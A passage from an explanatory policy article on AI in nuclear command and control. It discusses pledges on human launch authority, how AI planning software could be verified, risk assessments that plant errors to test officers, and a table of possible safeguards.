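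The 2022 statement could cover the missing steps if its three signatories explained what "informing" includes. If it includes all analysis of warning data, the signatories would have to say what human involvement in that analysis means, because fixed-rule software already does some of it. If it includes only the final briefing, the pledge leaves out the choice of threshold that removed 57 options. A useful definition would fall between these, perhaps covering any software that removes options, ranks them or attaches a deadline to them.

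Supporters of narrow pledges can argue that a simple rule is easier to agree on and harder to evade. They have a point, since a ban on automatic launch addresses the worst case, and Russia or North Korea might accept one long before they agreed to discuss how their staffs prepare options. But such a ban would not be evidence that people control the rest of the process.

None of the commitments covers how conventional operations affect an enemy's nuclear decisions. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, as quoted by Podvig, allows nuclear use on receiving "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which could describe a large conventional air raid. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to create uncertainty and doesn't show that Russia prefers to launch on warning. But AI that got hundreds of aircraft, drones and missiles into the air at once would make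 a conventional raid fit that description more closely, even if people kept complete control of every American nuclear weapon.

### Safeguards and how to check them

Past nuclear agreements relied on things that inspectors could measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Verifying a planning program is difficult because no comparable instrument can show whether it hides conventional options, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute.

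Inspectors could check a program without reading its code by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of an approved version. A match would show that nobody had changed the copy they inspected, but not that the military would use that copy in a war or that no other program was connected to the same network.

Su and colleagues therefore suggest that nuclear-armed states start by discussing which features of AI systems they find destabilising. States could then agree on principles for accountability, safety and reliability testing, backed by technical standards. Talks would be useful even without inspections. If China said it feared software that tracks mobile launchers, for example, the United States would know which exercises were most likely to alarm it. But each side might exaggerate its fears to restrict the other's best technology.

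The Federation of American Scientists proposes something the United States could do alone, a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command and in the maintenance of warheads. It would test three things:

- how often a model invents false information, using data like those it would receive in service
- whether operators still exercise judgement when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
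- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks, such as corrupted training data

The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would carry out the assessments. The chief AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal.

The second test is the most relevant to the pledges, because it could measure whether human control works. Evaluators could put wrong recommendations into realistic exercises and count how many the officers rejected. With 100 cases, a measured rejection rate of 90 percent would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The same exercise could test synchronisation if evaluators removed a good conventional option and recorded whether anyone asked for it. Congress's auditors could check the results in secret, although this would do little to reassure Beijing. Strategic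 Command would have a conflict of interest in helping to assess systems it wants to use, so an outside body should choose some of the cases.

*AI and Nuclear Command*, in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Another article in the issue is about ways to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear weapons operations. For a joint plan, one safeguard could be a requirement that every briefing include at least one non-nuclear option and state what would happen if the president waited. A government could check its own compliance afterwards from a record that nobody can alter. A foreign government would have to trust the first government's account or watch an exercise in which both countries used an invented scenario.

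Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding agreement among nuclear-armed states to prohibit automatic launch, with each state also writing the ban into its own law. They admit that verifying compliance might be impossible, but argue that a public commitment would still make a violation more damaging for the state responsible, and that other states could threaten sanctions if intelligence exposed one. They also recommend making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which would give a frightened government less reason to automate launch.

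| Safeguard | What could be checked | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on destabilising uses of AI | Whether later exercises and deployments match what a state said | Secret systems and honest intentions |
| Risk assessments with planted errors | Auditors can count how many errors officers catch | Behaviour in a real war, and the results as seen from abroad |
| A non-nuclear option in every briefing | Records of exercises and real briefings | Whether the option was a serious one |
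| A ban on automatic launch | Domestic laws, procedures and some intelligence | Software hidden inside a command post |
| Keeping warheads away from missiles or bombers | Inspectors can visit stores, and satellites can watch for movement | Warheads the state has not declared |

Physical delays are easier to verify than software. If crews need three hours to fetch and load warheads, faster software can't shorten that, and the other side has a chance to see the loading begin. China's practice of keeping most warheads apart from their missiles already provides some of this protection. But stored warheads are easier to destroy in a surprise attack. A state whose submarines could still retaliate could more easily accept the delay for its bombers and theatre weapons, which are also the weapons a joint plan would be most likely to combine with conventional forces.
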